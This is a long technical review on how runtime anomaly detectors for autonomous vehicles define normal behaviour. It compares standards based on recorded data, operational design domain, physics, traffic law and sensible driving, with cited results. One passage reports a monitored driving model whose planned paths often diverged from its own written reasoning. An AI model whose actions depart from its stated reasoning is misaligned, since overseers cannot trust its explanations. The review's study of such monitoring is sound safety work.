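# Defining Normal Behaviour for Runtime Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles

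## What an anomaly detector does and why it needs a standard of normal

An autonomous vehicle passes readings from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) through software that identifies objects, predicts how they will move, plans a path and steers along it. An anomaly detector is additional software that looks for departures from normal, such as a blinded camera, an animal in the road or a swerve with no cause. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann et al., 2020) defines an anomaly as an observation that deviates considerably from "some concept of normality". The definition doesn't specify that concept, so an engineer has to supply one before the software can detect anything. The concepts now in use for road vehicles differ on whether even some ordinary scenes are normal.

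### Checking a vehicle while it drives

An anomaly detector is a kind of runtime monitor, a component that checks a system while it operates and can raise a flag or trigger a response. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) contrasts monitoring with model checking, in which engineers use a mathematical model of a system to establish in advance whether a property holds on every possible execution. A monitor follows only the current execution and gives a verdict of true, false or undecided on the part it has seen so far. For example, whether a car will stop at a stop line is undecided while the car is still forty metres away.

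Developers monitor vehicles they have already tested because testing cannot rule out every failure. *Runtime Enforcement of Hybrid System Properties* (2026) gives the usual reasons: autonomous systems are too complex to verify completely, simulations rely on simplified models, and a system proved correct under certain assumptions can still fail when the environment violates them. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) therefore make it part of a monitor's job to confirm that design-time assumptions still hold on the road. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (2026) applies this to Autoware, an open-source driving system. It proves guarantees for an abstract model of the controller, then uses a monitor to check whether the real software stays close enough to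 the model for the proof to apply.

Checking behaviour against formal rules can take little computing power. *SENTIL* (2026) reports a trial in which a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap single-board computer, checked 60 rules 85 times a second during two hours of real driving and never missed its 11.76-millisecond deadline.

Some monitors check sensor input for problems such as dead pixels or a leaf on the windscreen, both of which are listed in *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (Breitenstein, Termöhlen and colleagues, 2021). Others check a model's output. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) describes monitors for an NVIDIA driving model that writes out its reasoning along with each planned path. The monitors compare the two. In 100 cases where the written reasoning was sound, the path failed to match it 26 times. Human reviewers judged 7 of those 26 paths unsafe,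 compared with 2 of the 74 that matched.

A monitor can also watch the behaviour of the ego vehicle (the vehicle that carries it) or of other road users, such as a driver on a side street who runs a stop sign. A flag on the ego vehicle suggests a fault in its software or hardware, while a flag on another driver indicates a hazard that the ego vehicle may be handling well.

### Score, stored description and threshold

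Whatever they watch, most detectors share one form. Abrar and Hariri (2023), in *An Anomaly Behavior Analysis Framework for Securing Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, write a detector as a pair D = (f, M). M is a stored description of normal. The function f compares an observation s with M and returns an anomaly score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means more abnormal. The detector raises a flag when the score exceeds a threshold T, which the engineer sets in advance:

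f(s, M) > T

Abrar and Hariri tried this on a model car weighing 2.7 kilograms. They recorded 45,001 rows of undisturbed driving, including speed, steering angle, distance to obstacles and yaw rate (how fast the car turns about its vertical axis). Then they shone a laser into the car's depth camera to interfere with its braking and recorded about 44,000 more rows.

The same form covers detectors that look quite different. Ruff and colleagues take M to be a probability distribution over normal observations, with density p⁺, and count x as anomalous when p⁺(x) ≤ τ, so a low density corresponds to a high score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) examines detectors in which M consists of a trained neural network and its training data. M can also be a set of equations or a written rule, and f then measures the size of the mismatch or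 violation.

A detector can raise a false alarm by flagging something harmless, or make a missed detection by failing to flag something that matters. What matters depends on the detector's purpose. In Abrar and Hariri's work, it is a laser attack in progress. Raising T reduces false alarms but increases missed detections, so researchers often try every value of T, plot the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal cases flagged, and report the area under that curve, called the AUROC. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than random guessing.

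A change of design can also reduce one kind of error while increasing the other. *Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests a two-step monitor on 235 computer-generated driving clips, counting a clip as anomalous if the ego vehicle acts inappropriately. The monitor first predicts, from video that ends before the outcome, whether the scene requires the car to continue, slow, stop or wait, and then compares that prediction with what the car did. A simpler monitor that judged each clip in one step missed 51 of the 110 anomalies and raised 9 false alarms on the 125 normal clips. The two-step monitor missed 25 anomalies and raised 15 false alarms. That looks like a good trade-off on this test set, where nearly half the clips are anomalous, but anomalies are much rarer on real roads.

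### Single, contextual and collective anomalies

Researchers sort anomalies by how much information a detector needs to recognise them. A single anomaly, or point anomaly, is abnormal by itself, such as Breitenstein and colleagues' example of a bear in the middle of a residential street. A contextual anomaly is a familiar thing in the wrong setting, such as a tree lying across the road after a storm instead of standing beside it. A collective anomaly is a group of observations that are abnormal only together. *A Survey of Anomaly Detection in In-Vehicle Networks* (2024) gives the example of two successive speed readings that are each within the car's range but imply an acceleration the car can't achieve.

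M must represent something different to detect each kind of anomaly. In the notation of Ruff and colleagues, a single anomaly is improbable under p⁺(x), a contextual one under p⁺(x | t), where t is the context, and a collective one under the joint distribution of the whole group. A detector that stores only the normal range of speeds will accept both speed readings, because it has no information about how one reading follows another.

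Sorting anomalies into types still does not settle whether something is abnormal. Breitenstein and colleagues class a rush-hour traffic jam as a collective anomaly because it contains known objects in unusual numbers. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, criticise another taxonomy for the same choice. They point out that the existing Level 3 systems from BMW and Daimler, which drive the car under set conditions while a human stands ready to take over, operate only in jams, so a jam is normal for those cars.

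### The fallen tree under five standards

Abrar and Hariri begin by dividing all driving events into a normal set and an abnormal set, with no overlap and nothing left out. This was easy in their experiment because a timer recorded when the laser was on, but a public road has no such timer. Ruff and colleagues observe that the true law of normal behaviour is usually unknown, although it is available in a few settings, such as parts of physics, and people sometimes specify it themselves, as in legal codes.

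Work on road vehicles uses five standards of normal. The first counts driving as normal when it resembles the data developers collected. The second is competence, which covers the inputs for which a model's output is correct (its model scope) and the road types, weather and speeds for which engineers designed the system (its operational design domain, or ODD). The third is physical and counts an observation as normal when it agrees with the laws of motion and with readings from independent sensors. The fourth is legal and counts behaviour as normal when it complies with traffic law. The fifth is sensible driving, meaning what a careful and experienced driver would do in that situation.

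In a hypothetical example, the monitor tracks the ego vehicle's behaviour on a two-lane country road where a fallen tree blocks its lane. A solid line separates the lanes, and the oncoming lane is clear for 200 metres. The ego vehicle slows to 15 km/h, crosses the line, passes the tree and returns to its lane.

| Standard | What M holds | Flag? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | The developer's driving logs | Yes | The logs contain almost no cases of a car crossing a solid line to pass a tree |
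| What the system can handle | Model scope and ODD | No | The perception model finds the tree, and a country road in dry daylight lies inside the ODD |
| Physics and independent sensors | Equations of motion, plus a second sensor | No | Speed, steering and yaw rate fit together, and camera and lidar place the tree at the same spot |
| Traffic law | The rule on solid lines | Depends on the jurisdiction | A bare rule forbids the crossing, while some codes make an exception for obstructions |
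| Sensible driving | What a careful driver would do here | No | A careful driver would check the oncoming lane, cross and return |

Until someone chooses a row, the scene shows only that a car moved about three metres to the left and came back. Neither s nor f can make that movement anomalous without an M.

Two of the verdicts could easily change. When recorded driving is the standard of normal, the flag depends on which drives the developer happened to collect. Schmidt and colleagues define a corner case as a sample with nearly zero probability under the training data, and they accept that such cases stop being corner cases once developers add them to the data. Adding a few hundred drives recorded after storms would remove the flag, even though the tree, the line and the risk would be the same.

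Whether the manoeuvre is legal depends on how the rule is worded. Florida's statute on no-passing zones, as published by the Florida Senate, exempts a driver who crosses safely and briefly, and only as far as necessary, to avoid an obstruction. A monitor built on that text would accept the manoeuvre. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes a formal version of the solid-line rule with an exception for bypassing a stalled vehicle with caution. A monitor with only that exception would flag the crossing, because the obstruction is a tree. Either monitor also needs software that turns camera images into the event "crossed a solid line", and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats a monitor's validity as dependent on that translation.

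If the ego vehicle stops behind the tree and stays there, it does not break the strict legal rule, and the logs contain many stationary cars. But a sensible driver would have moved on long ago. *An ontology-based approach to relax traffic regulation for autonomous vehicle assistance* (2012) describes nearly the same case, with a broken-down car in place of the tree. A vehicle that strictly obeyed the rules could wait for hours, whereas a human driver would check the oncoming lane and cross. Adejumo and colleagues conclude more generally that the label applies to the scene and the action together. Braking for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard is anomalous and driving on is normal, but if a charged fire hose lies across the lane, braking is normal and driving on is anomalous.

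Designers of a detector still have to choose a standard of normal if they define anomalies by their results. *Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes that an anomaly in driving should mean a deviation that leads to a hazard or a system failure, and uses simulated crashes and departures from the road to label its examples. This definition is appealing because it excludes harmless oddities. But outcomes can supply labels only afterwards, and a monitor has to flag an anomaly before the crash, so it still needs some description of normal to compare against.

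### What an accuracy figure measures

The field's most common term for an unfamiliar input, out-of-distribution (OOD), has the same gap. It roughly means unlike the data used to train a model, but *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) reports that it has no generally agreed precise definition. The paper separates two meanings. An input can be OOD because it comes from a different distribution than the training set, or because a particular model can't handle it. These meanings differ because a model may fail on a rare input even when the distribution has not shifted. The operational design domain (ODD) complicates the term further. Hodge and colleagues show that a rare European traffic sign can be OOD for the sign detector of a car built for Europe and still lie inside that car's ODD.

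Li and colleagues argue that many popular detectors test whether the network's internal features look unusual, or whether the network is unsure which label to give, rather than whether the input comes from a different distribution. A network trained only to tell cars from trucks may label a dog a truck with full confidence, because nothing in its training required it to learn what distinguishes dogs. In one demonstration, a feature-based detector on a network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks reached an AUROC of 0.537 at detecting dogs, where 0.5 is chance level.

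Published scores therefore need careful reading. Solaas, Tuptuk and Mariconti (2024), in *Systematic Review*, examined 203 studies of anomaly detection in connected and autonomous vehicles. The studies mostly reported accuracy, precision (the share of flags that were right), recall (the share of anomalies caught) and F1, which combines precision and recall. Most trained on real vehicle data, but the researchers often injected artificial anomalies, so "anomaly" in those studies means whatever they injected. Bogdoll, Hamdard and colleagues (2024), in *AnoVox*, found that most driving benchmarks don't define normality. Some benchmark designers delete a few classes of object from the training data and then count those objects as anomalies, so a detector can score well by flagging things people would find ordinary.

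Adejumo and colleagues' two-step monitor reached 83.0% accuracy, while always answering "normal" would have scored 53.2%. Each clip was labelled with the behaviour that the researchers had asked a video generator to depict, so the accuracy figure measures agreement with their view of sensible driving, not legality or crash rates. It also combines two abilities that differed widely in a variant of the monitor, which caught 65 of 70 needless reactions to harmless things but only 19 of 40 failures to react to a real hazard.

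Bogdoll and colleagues propose writing down the standard of normal. Their definition lists the recording vehicle, its sensors and its driving style, the places, weather and times of day, and the road users present and how they behave. They argue that the training data should determine what goes on this list, rather than experts' ideas of what is strange.

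## Normal as resemblance to recorded driving

The case for using recorded driving as the standard of normal starts from the fact that nobody can list every hazard, but anyone with a fleet can record ordinary driving. Le, Manhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios*, argue that an exhaustive list of hazardous scenarios is impractical, that manual analysis misses subtle patterns, and that labelled examples of extreme events are too rare to train on. Bogdoll (2025), in *Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Driving*, collects similar remarks from practitioners, including one from P. Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University: "you can't ever identify all the edge cases". A detector that has learned what ordinary driving looks like doesn't need such a list, because it flags whatever departs from the record, which could include hazards no engineer imagined.

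Le and colleagues tried this on 100 hours of test drives on public roads in Europe. They cut the recordings into six-second windows and described each one by a few features, such as rain, lane keeping, time to collision and the change in speed relative to the top speed. (Braking from 200 to 180 km/h gives 0.1 on that last feature, while braking from 30 to 10 km/h gives 0.67.) Their detector passes the features through neural networks with random weights, then splits the data at random places until every window stands alone. An unusual window needs few splits. If h is the number of splits, E(h) its average over many random trees and c a normalising constant, the anomaly score is

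s = 2^(−E(h)/c)

and values near 1 are the most anomalous. Of the 100 windows with the highest scores, 84 matched hazard rules that the researchers had written by hand for checking, such as a large change of speed on a wet road. Of 100 random windows, 12 matched. (Even 12 is surprisingly many, since the rules marked only about 2% of the dataset.)

This is decent evidence that rarity and hazard overlap, but the rules used the same features as the detector, so some of the agreement was built in. The 16 windows that matched no rule matter most to the argument because they would include any hazard that nobody had listed. They would also include false alarms, and a comparison with hand-written rules can't separate the two.

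### Autoencoders and reconstruction error

A common way to learn from recorded driving is to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then tries to rebuild it. Stocco and Tonella (2021), in *Confidence‐driven weighted retraining for predicting safety‐critical failures in autonomous driving systems*, describe the procedure for camera images. An encoder turns an image x, made of D numbers, into a much shorter code z. A decoder turns z back into an image x′. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the reconstruction error, usually the mean squared difference between the two images:

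L(x, x′) = (1/D) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The code is too short to hold a full copy of the image, so the network has to rely on patterns that recur in the training images. It should therefore rebuild familiar roads better than unfamiliar ones, which lets L serve as the anomaly score.

If the code is too short, the network rebuilds even ordinary images poorly and the monitor raises false alarms. If it is too long, the network may also rebuild anomalies well, causing the monitor to miss them.

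To set the threshold, Stocco and Tonella compute L for ordinary images and fit a Gamma distribution to the results, a skewed curve for positive quantities with one parameter for shape and one for scale. The engineer then picks an accepted false-alarm rate ε, and the threshold T is the value that satisfies

P(L > T) = ε

With ε = 0.05, T is the 95th percentile of the fitted curve. For one version of the autoencoder, this gave thresholds of 318, 326 and 253 on three tracks in the same simulator, so what counted as too large an error depended on the track.

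T depends only on ordinary driving and the engineer's tolerance for false alarms, not on any hazard. By design, the monitor will flag about 5% of ordinary frames, or one every second and a half on average at 13 frames a second. Stocco and Tonella smooth the score over one second when they predict failures, so that a single odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

SelfOracle, a tool from 2020, used an autoencoder of this kind to predict when a simulated car would crash or leave the road. The car steered with DAVE-2, a network that had learned lane keeping by imitating a human driver. Stocco and Tonella tested SelfOracle's original autoencoder again in 2021, after training it only on sunny laps. In new sunny drives of two laps each, it raised an average of 156 likely false alarms per track. They then increased the rain until the car failed. The autoencoder warned three seconds ahead in an average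 of 66% of the sequences that led to a failure, with 100% on a lakeside track and 36% on a jungle track.

These early results came from a simulator with one car and no other traffic. Stocco and Tonella later retrained the monitor on its own false alarms, and other researchers switched from comparing pixels to comparing learned features or predictions.

### Distance in a learned feature space

A perception network already turns each image into internal features, and a detector can measure how far those features lie from the ones it has stored. Schmidt and colleagues pass every training image through the encoder of a segmentation network, which labels each pixel as road, car and so on. They average each feature over the whole image, which leaves one vector per image, and store all the vectors. For a new image with vector z, the anomaly score is the squared distance to its 50th-nearest stored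 neighbour:

s = ‖z − z₍₅₀₎‖²

Here M, the stored description of normal, is a compressed copy of the record itself.

The detector was trained on Cityscapes, a standard set of urban street images without bad weather. It separated Cityscapes from Indian street scenes with an AUROC of 0.998, and from a dataset of fog, rain, snow and night driving with 0.999. A simpler method that averaged the network's uncertainty over all pixels performed poorly. One version scored 0.095 on the Indian scenes, far below chance, because the network was on average less uncertain about them than about Cityscapes.

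The distance detector also scored 0.999 on A2D2, a driving dataset that Schmidt and colleagues had included as an example of a minor change, so it separated the minor change just as well as it did the major one. A large distance shows that an image differs from Cityscapes, and a new camera may cause that difference as easily as a new country.

The results for simulated fog were more reassuring. In light fog, the detector's AUROC was only 0.68, but one of the segmentation models still scored 75.8 on a standard accuracy measure. In the thickest fog, the AUROC rose to 0.985 and the model's score fell to 68.5. So the detector mostly missed fog that had little effect on segmentation accuracy, although results from one kind of weather can't establish that unfamiliar inputs cause errors in general.

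### World models

A detector that looks at one image at a time can't recognise behaviour that is strange only as a sequence. Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Potential of World Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, propose using a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change given the actions of the ego vehicle. It has three parts. One embeds the sensor observation oₜ into an internal state sₜ, one predicts the next state from the current state and the action aₜ, and one decodes a state back into an observation:

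p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ),  p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ),  p(oₜ | sₜ)

To check for anomalies, the monitor takes recent sensor data and the planner's intended steering and acceleration. It predicts several possible futures and measures how much they differ from the sensor data that then arrives. Including the planned actions helps because the monitor should then be able to predict a change of view caused by the car's own turn, but not a sudden swerve by another car.

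Detection depends on the model failing to predict what it has never seen. Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues warn that well-trained autoencoders sometimes reconstruct unseen things well, which keeps the error small, so the monitor misses them. In 2023 they knew of no detector that applied a full world model to sensor data. Bogdoll's dissertation has since presented one, trained on unlabelled camera and lidar data, and reports that it outperforms the most relevant earlier method that needs no labels.

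### The 2026 JEPA monitor

Predicting every pixel wastes effort on details that don't matter for driving. Fertig, Chandra Sekaran and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring Framework for Automotive Time Series Data using JEPA Embeddings*, use a joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts an internal representation of the missing data instead of the data itself. Their monitor checks the list of surrounding road users that the car's planner relies on. It works in four steps:

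1. A tracking program turns lidar data into a series of positions, speeds and headings for each road user.
2. During training, the software blanks out four time steps of each series. One encoder reads the incomplete series and a second encoder reads the complete one.
3. A small network predicts the second encoder's output for the missing steps, and training reduces the prediction error. The second encoder's weights are a slow moving average of the first's, which helps stop both encoders from producing the same output for every input.
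4. After training, the first encoder summarises each track in 32 numbers, and a standard outlier method compares them with the summaries of the training tracks.

No step requires an example of an anomaly. Fertig and colleagues trained the monitor on 18,253 tracks from nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 real traffic scenes of 20 seconds each, and tested it on 3,841 others. They knew of no public dataset with labelled anomalies in such tracks, so they created anomalies by copying each test track and adding about 5 m/s to the speed at one time step.

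| Measure | Best result on the raw tracks | JEPA summaries with the same type of outlier method | JEPA summaries with the method that had the highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.698 | 0.791 | 0.877 |
| Anomalies caught at 1% false alarms | 14.8% | 11.4% | 23.4% |
| Anomalies caught at 5% false alarms | 28.5% | 38.8% | 52.9% |
| False alarms when catching 95% of anomalies | 59.7% | 69% | 52.8% |

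Fertig and colleagues conclude that the monitor still works under a strict limit on false alarms. That seems fair if it is used to collect interesting cases, but a monitor that misses three in four anomalies can't be the only protection against them. The test is also narrow. An error of 18 km/h at one moment resembles a sensor or tracking fault, so the results provide little evidence about how well the monitor would detect a real driver behaving strangely. A simpler check for the same fault could compare the reported speed with the change in position.

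The design suits a monitor that doesn't intervene in the driving and only flags tracks that the manufacturer can analyse afterwards. Fertig and colleagues place it within ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which calls for monitoring after approval to find unknown and potentially hazardous situations. They treat the known situations, areas 1 and 2 of the standard's four, as normal, and the unknown ones, areas 3 and 4, as anomalous. Data from training and testing counts as known, and anything missing from it or poorly represented in it counts as unknown.

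The weakest step is treating known situations as normal. Fertig and colleagues justify it by assuming that the vehicle can handle whatever appeared in its training and test data. But a car can handle a situation badly even when its developer has hours of recordings of it.

### Choosing what to record

All of these detectors take the recorded driving as given, but someone chose the car, the place and the weather. Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues conclude that researchers can properly compare two detectors only if both learn from the same prescribed training set. If one team trains only in dry weather and another includes rain, a flag on a wet road is correct for the first detector but a false alarm for the second, so the same labels can't be used to score both. Bogdoll and colleagues observed in 2023 that researchers typically had no common training set.

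AnoVox, the benchmark by Bogdoll and colleagues that lists what counts as normal, supplies one. It runs in the driving simulator CARLA, because a large unlabelled collection of real driving would certainly contain some anomalies. Its formal definition has three categories:

- **Ego:** a Lincoln MKZ with a stated set of sensors, driven by one of the simulator's standard driving programs.
- **Domain:** eight simulated areas, with listed kinds of weather at noon or sunset.
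- **Physical entities:** vehicles and pedestrians from the simulator's library, moving under its standard controls.

Applied strictly, this definition makes an uneventful drive at midnight abnormal. It also makes some behaviour abnormal only because it was left out of the training data. Bogdoll and colleagues call hard braking by other vehicles very typical of everyday traffic. But they wanted sudden braking by the car in front to count as an anomaly, so they removed scenarios with hard braking from the training data. They also gave a separate label to cars that reroute around an obstacle in the test scenes, because the program that steers those cars is absent from the training data.

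That exposes decisions that a real dataset would hide, though it may look artificial. It also changed how well existing detectors performed. Bogdoll and colleagues trained two leading methods on AnoVox's normal data, without any sample anomalies. The camera method had an AUROC of only 0.573, and the lidar method scored 0.433, which is below chance. When a cow stood in the road, the lidar method's confidence was as high for the cow as for the ground, and it mostly classified the cow as a car.

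Some of this collapse comes from how the experiment was set up. The researchers scored results on a grid of half-metre cubes, which is harsher than scoring the images or lidar points, and they used only 2,975 training frames. But the camera method had done well on older benchmarks, where an anomaly is roughly anything outside the Cityscapes list of object classes. Recognising that an object isn't on a list of classes appears to be easier than recognising that it was absent from the training data.

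### Corner cases according to experts and according to data

Researchers often call rare or difficult driving situations corner cases, and they identify them in two ways. The taxonomy by Breitenstein and colleagues relies on expert judgement and sorts cases into levels, from faulty pixels up to whole traffic scenarios. Heidecker and colleagues later extended this taxonomy to other sensors and to faults in the driving system's models. Schmidt and colleagues instead identify corner cases by looking at what a model's training data covers.

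They define two types of corner case. In a semantic corner case, part of the scene contains something new, so its label y has almost no probability under the training data (P(y) ≈ 0). In a covariate corner case, the contents are familiar (P(y) > 0), but the whole input x looks different, as in fog (P(x) ≈ 0). Most of the expert levels can be expressed in these terms.

| Expert level | Example | Status under the training-data definition |
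|---|---|---|
| Pixel | An overexposed image | Covariate corner case, unless the training data includes such images |
| Domain | Fog or an unfamiliar country | Covariate corner case, unless the training data covers it |
| Object | An unfamiliar animal | Semantic corner case, unless the training data includes it |
| Scene | A known object in an unusual place | A corner case only if the model's output depends on location |
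| Scenario | A child who may step out from behind parked cars | Not decidable from one image |

The data-based definition is more useful for a detector because it defines normal behaviour differently for cars with different training. The disagreement over traffic jams arose because the expert taxonomy can't account for these differences. The taxonomy is better as a checklist for test engineers, who need to think of cases before they have data on them.

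The translation fails for the bottom row of the table. The expert taxonomy includes "risky scenarios", which appeared in training but could still end in a collision. Comparing driving with the record gives a detector no basis for flagging them, because the record includes them. Schmidt and colleagues leave these scenarios outside their framework and say that they require the car to adapt its behaviour, for example by slowing near parked cars.

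Bogdoll's dissertation tries to keep both approaches by adopting the expert levels but defining an external anomaly as something in the car's surroundings that has low likelihood under the training data. To make "risky scenarios" fit this definition, Bogdoll drops the requirement that the pattern be known, although risky scenarios with known patterns still occur in traffic.

### When an anomaly joins the training data

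A corner case is no longer a corner case once the training data covers it, so Schmidt and colleagues suggest that developers collect more examples of such cases or generate them artificially.

This works well when the car also learns how to handle the scene. Bogdoll trains a driving program on objects that block a lane, much like the fallen tree, and rewards it for making a controlled exception to the traffic rules and using the oncoming lane. The car then learns how to respond at about the same time as the scene stops counting as an anomaly.

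The label can also change when the car has learned nothing. Bogdoll, Bosch and colleagues point out that large real-world datasets contain unlabelled anomalies. A detector trained on them learns to treat these anomalies as normal, although no one has decided that it should.

*Towards Anomaly Detectors that Learn Continuously* (Stocco and Tonella, 2020) proposes reducing SelfOracle's false alarms by retraining the monitor on the images that caused them. Whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the software checks how the car is driving. It measures the car's distance from the centre of the road, and it runs the steering network many times with random parts switched off to measure how much the outputs vary. If the car is close to the centre or the outputs vary little, the software treats the alarm as false and adds the image to the monitor's training set. It doesn't retrain the steering network,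 because the new images come without correct steering angles.

On the lakeside track, retraining cut the false-alarm rate from 5.12% to 0.09% in sunny weather and from 13.48% to 1.05% in light rain. The monitor still detected both failures that occurred in the rain, but two failures are too few to show that it remained as sensitive as before.

The 2021 work tested this more thoroughly, on three tracks and in heavier rain. It also replaced the earlier training method, which copied falsely flagged images several times. The copying enlarged the training set and made the autoencoder worse at rebuilding images it had previously handled well. The new method gives each image a weight based on its reconstruction error. With a code of 16 numbers and the distance from the road's centre as the check, the average number of likely false alarms per track fell from 149 to 3. The monitor caught 91% of failure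 sequences three seconds ahead, up from 73%.

These large improvements required no change to the steering network. The monitor came to treat light rain as normal because the car had already driven through it without trouble. Stocco and Tonella recognise that if the car drives acceptably through something that should count as an anomaly, the monitor may learn to ignore similar cases, including ones where the car will crash. Their monitor still measures resemblance to recorded images, but those images are now selected according to how well the car drove.

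## Normal as what the system can handle

When Stocco and Tonella retrained their monitor on its own false alarms, the car's performance began to influence which images counted as normal. A more radical version of this idea judges whether a scene is normal solely by whether the system will cope with it, however strange it looks.

The case for this standard rests on the purpose of a monitor, which Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* is to catch a neural network's wrong answers before they spread through the rest of the system. They say researchers adopted resemblance to training data as a proxy for this goal because they believed that a network has learned whatever its training data contains. But a monitor that checks only for this resemblance can discard a correct answer on an unfamiliar image or let through a wrong answer on a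 familiar one.

This argument is strong for a monitor that can brake the car, because passengers gain nothing when the car stops for an odd-looking lorry it could have passed safely. But it is hard to know what the system can handle. Developers can declare it in advance or try to work out which inputs a particular model gets right, and the two approaches often give different answers.

### The operational design domain

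The operational design domain (ODD) declares the conditions for which engineers designed the system. The usual definition, which appears in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026), allows restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and can require or exclude particular traffic or road features. *Towards Runtime Detection of Novel Traffic Situations* (Saxena, Grundt and colleagues, 2025) also requires developers to have tested the vehicle rigorously in those conditions and shown that it operates safely. If a car was designed for rain but never tested in it, rain would be part of its ODD only under the usual definition.

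To check an ODD during operation, engineers turn it into limits on quantities that sensors can measure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives an example for software that finds the runway in camera images as an aircraft lands. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away along its approach, with a roll of no more than 10° either way and a pitch between −8° and 0°. Three more ranges cover its yaw and the angles of its path. The runway must also have distinctive markings and be fully visible, in clear daylight and good weather. The monitor takes the aircraft's position and attitude from other sensors and rejects an image if any value is out of range.

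A comparable rule for a car might allow driving only on motorways, in daylight, below 130 km/h and without heavy rain. The monitor would need a map position, a clock, a speed reading and a rain sensor, but not the camera image. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify monitors built on explicit rules, which is an advantage over a learned anomaly score.

Such a monitor can check only what it can measure. The aircraft monitor does not check weather or light, although the ODD restricts both, because the dataset does not record them. It would also miss a blurred lens, since blur changes neither the aircraft's position nor its attitude.

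An ODD is also hard to write precisely. Dario and colleagues observe that engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the conditions in which a system will work. The software that most needs an ODD is therefore the hardest to write one for. Training data may also fall outside the ODD. Only about 64% of the 12,212 training images in the runway dataset fell inside it, and Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training their model.

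Leaving the ODD is not necessarily dangerous, because a system may perform worse there without causing a safety problem. Failures inside the ODD are more worrying, because an ODD monitor flags none of them. For example, if a car fails to detect a broken-down van on a dry motorway at noon, all the readings the monitor checks are still in range.

### Known and verified traffic situations

Road type and weather reveal little about what other road users are doing. Saxena and colleagues therefore propose a catalogue of traffic situations that experts consider part of the ODD, each written as a logical formula. If σ is the current situation and TC the catalogue, the monitor's verdict is

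Mon(σ, TC) = known, if σ satisfies at least one description S in TC
Mon(σ, TC) = novel, otherwise

In their example, a data-collection car starts on a two-lane motorway with an empty catalogue, so everything is novel and the car records all of it. After the first day, experts add three descriptions: the ego vehicle in the left lane, the ego vehicle in the right lane with no other car in range, and another car in the left lane at least 50 metres behind. The car then records only situations that match none of these descriptions. This saves a lot of storage, since a vehicle with cameras, radar and lidar produces around 5 gigabytes a second. Engineers can also see exactly why the monitor classified a situation as known, which they can't do with an autoencoder.

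The descriptions leave out any object that their vocabulary doesn't include. The example has only two classes of object, lanes and cars, so a tree lying across the right lane would count as known as long as no other car was in range. The catalogue is also closer to a record of past driving than to a measure of competence, because the experts add a situation once they have enough data on it, and no step in the example tests whether the car drives safely there.

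*Engineering of Safe Autonomous Vehicles* (Mauritz, 2019) describes a test of an industrial lane-change assistant for motorways. Engineers ran the assistant through 24 simulated test cases, just under 15 minutes of driving, while software checked its behaviour against written requirements. The software found that the assistant met the requirements in 16 cases. Mauritz stored the 77 distinct situations that the assistant encountered in those cases. Each is stored as a coarse description that records, for example, how a nearby car's relative speed compares with a set limit, but not the speed itself.

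Mauritz then measured how much other driving matched one of the 77, using random simulated traffic and recordings from two German motorways.

| Driving | Matched a verified situation | Unverified, correct behaviour | Unverified, incorrect behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random simulated traffic, four runs | 12.19–16.74% | 82.25–87.81% | 0–2.17% |
| A39 motorway, 6 min 34 s | 1.57% | 96.45% | 1.98% |
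| A2 motorway, 5 min 53 s | 0.68% | 96.62% | 2.70% |

If the monitor had flagged every unverified situation, it would have flagged more than 98% of ordinary motorway driving, and the system was behaving correctly in about 97% of those flagged cases. A strict standard of verified competence can therefore be far narrower than what the system can actually handle.

Mauritz next built seven more complex test cases from the A2 recording, which raised the number of stored situations to 369 and coverage of that recording to 10.37%. Even this coverage figure is generous, because the new tests came from the same drive used to measure it and the assistant behaved incorrectly in three of the seven. Because there were so few tests, Mauritz still counted the situations from those three as "verified".

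Coarser descriptions would raise coverage but would also group situations that the assistant handles differently. Mauritz therefore treats any incorrect behaviour in a verified situation as a sign that the descriptions are inadequate. No such behaviour occurred, but on the real motorways only about 170 of nearly 15,000 situations matched a verified one, so there was little opportunity to observe it. A fault that depends on a detail missing from the description would not be flagged.

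Written requirements can be wrong too. One prohibited lane changes whenever the car was more than 0.4 metres from the centre of its lane. Every lane change takes the car beyond that distance, so the software at first judged all of them unsafe.

### Model scope

A model's actual competence is its model scope. Guérin and colleagues define it for a model f (here the network under supervision, not a scoring function) and an oracle Ω, which gives the true answer for every input x in the set X of possible inputs:

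D_f = { x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x) }

The ideal monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects every other input, which is out-of-model-scope (OMS).

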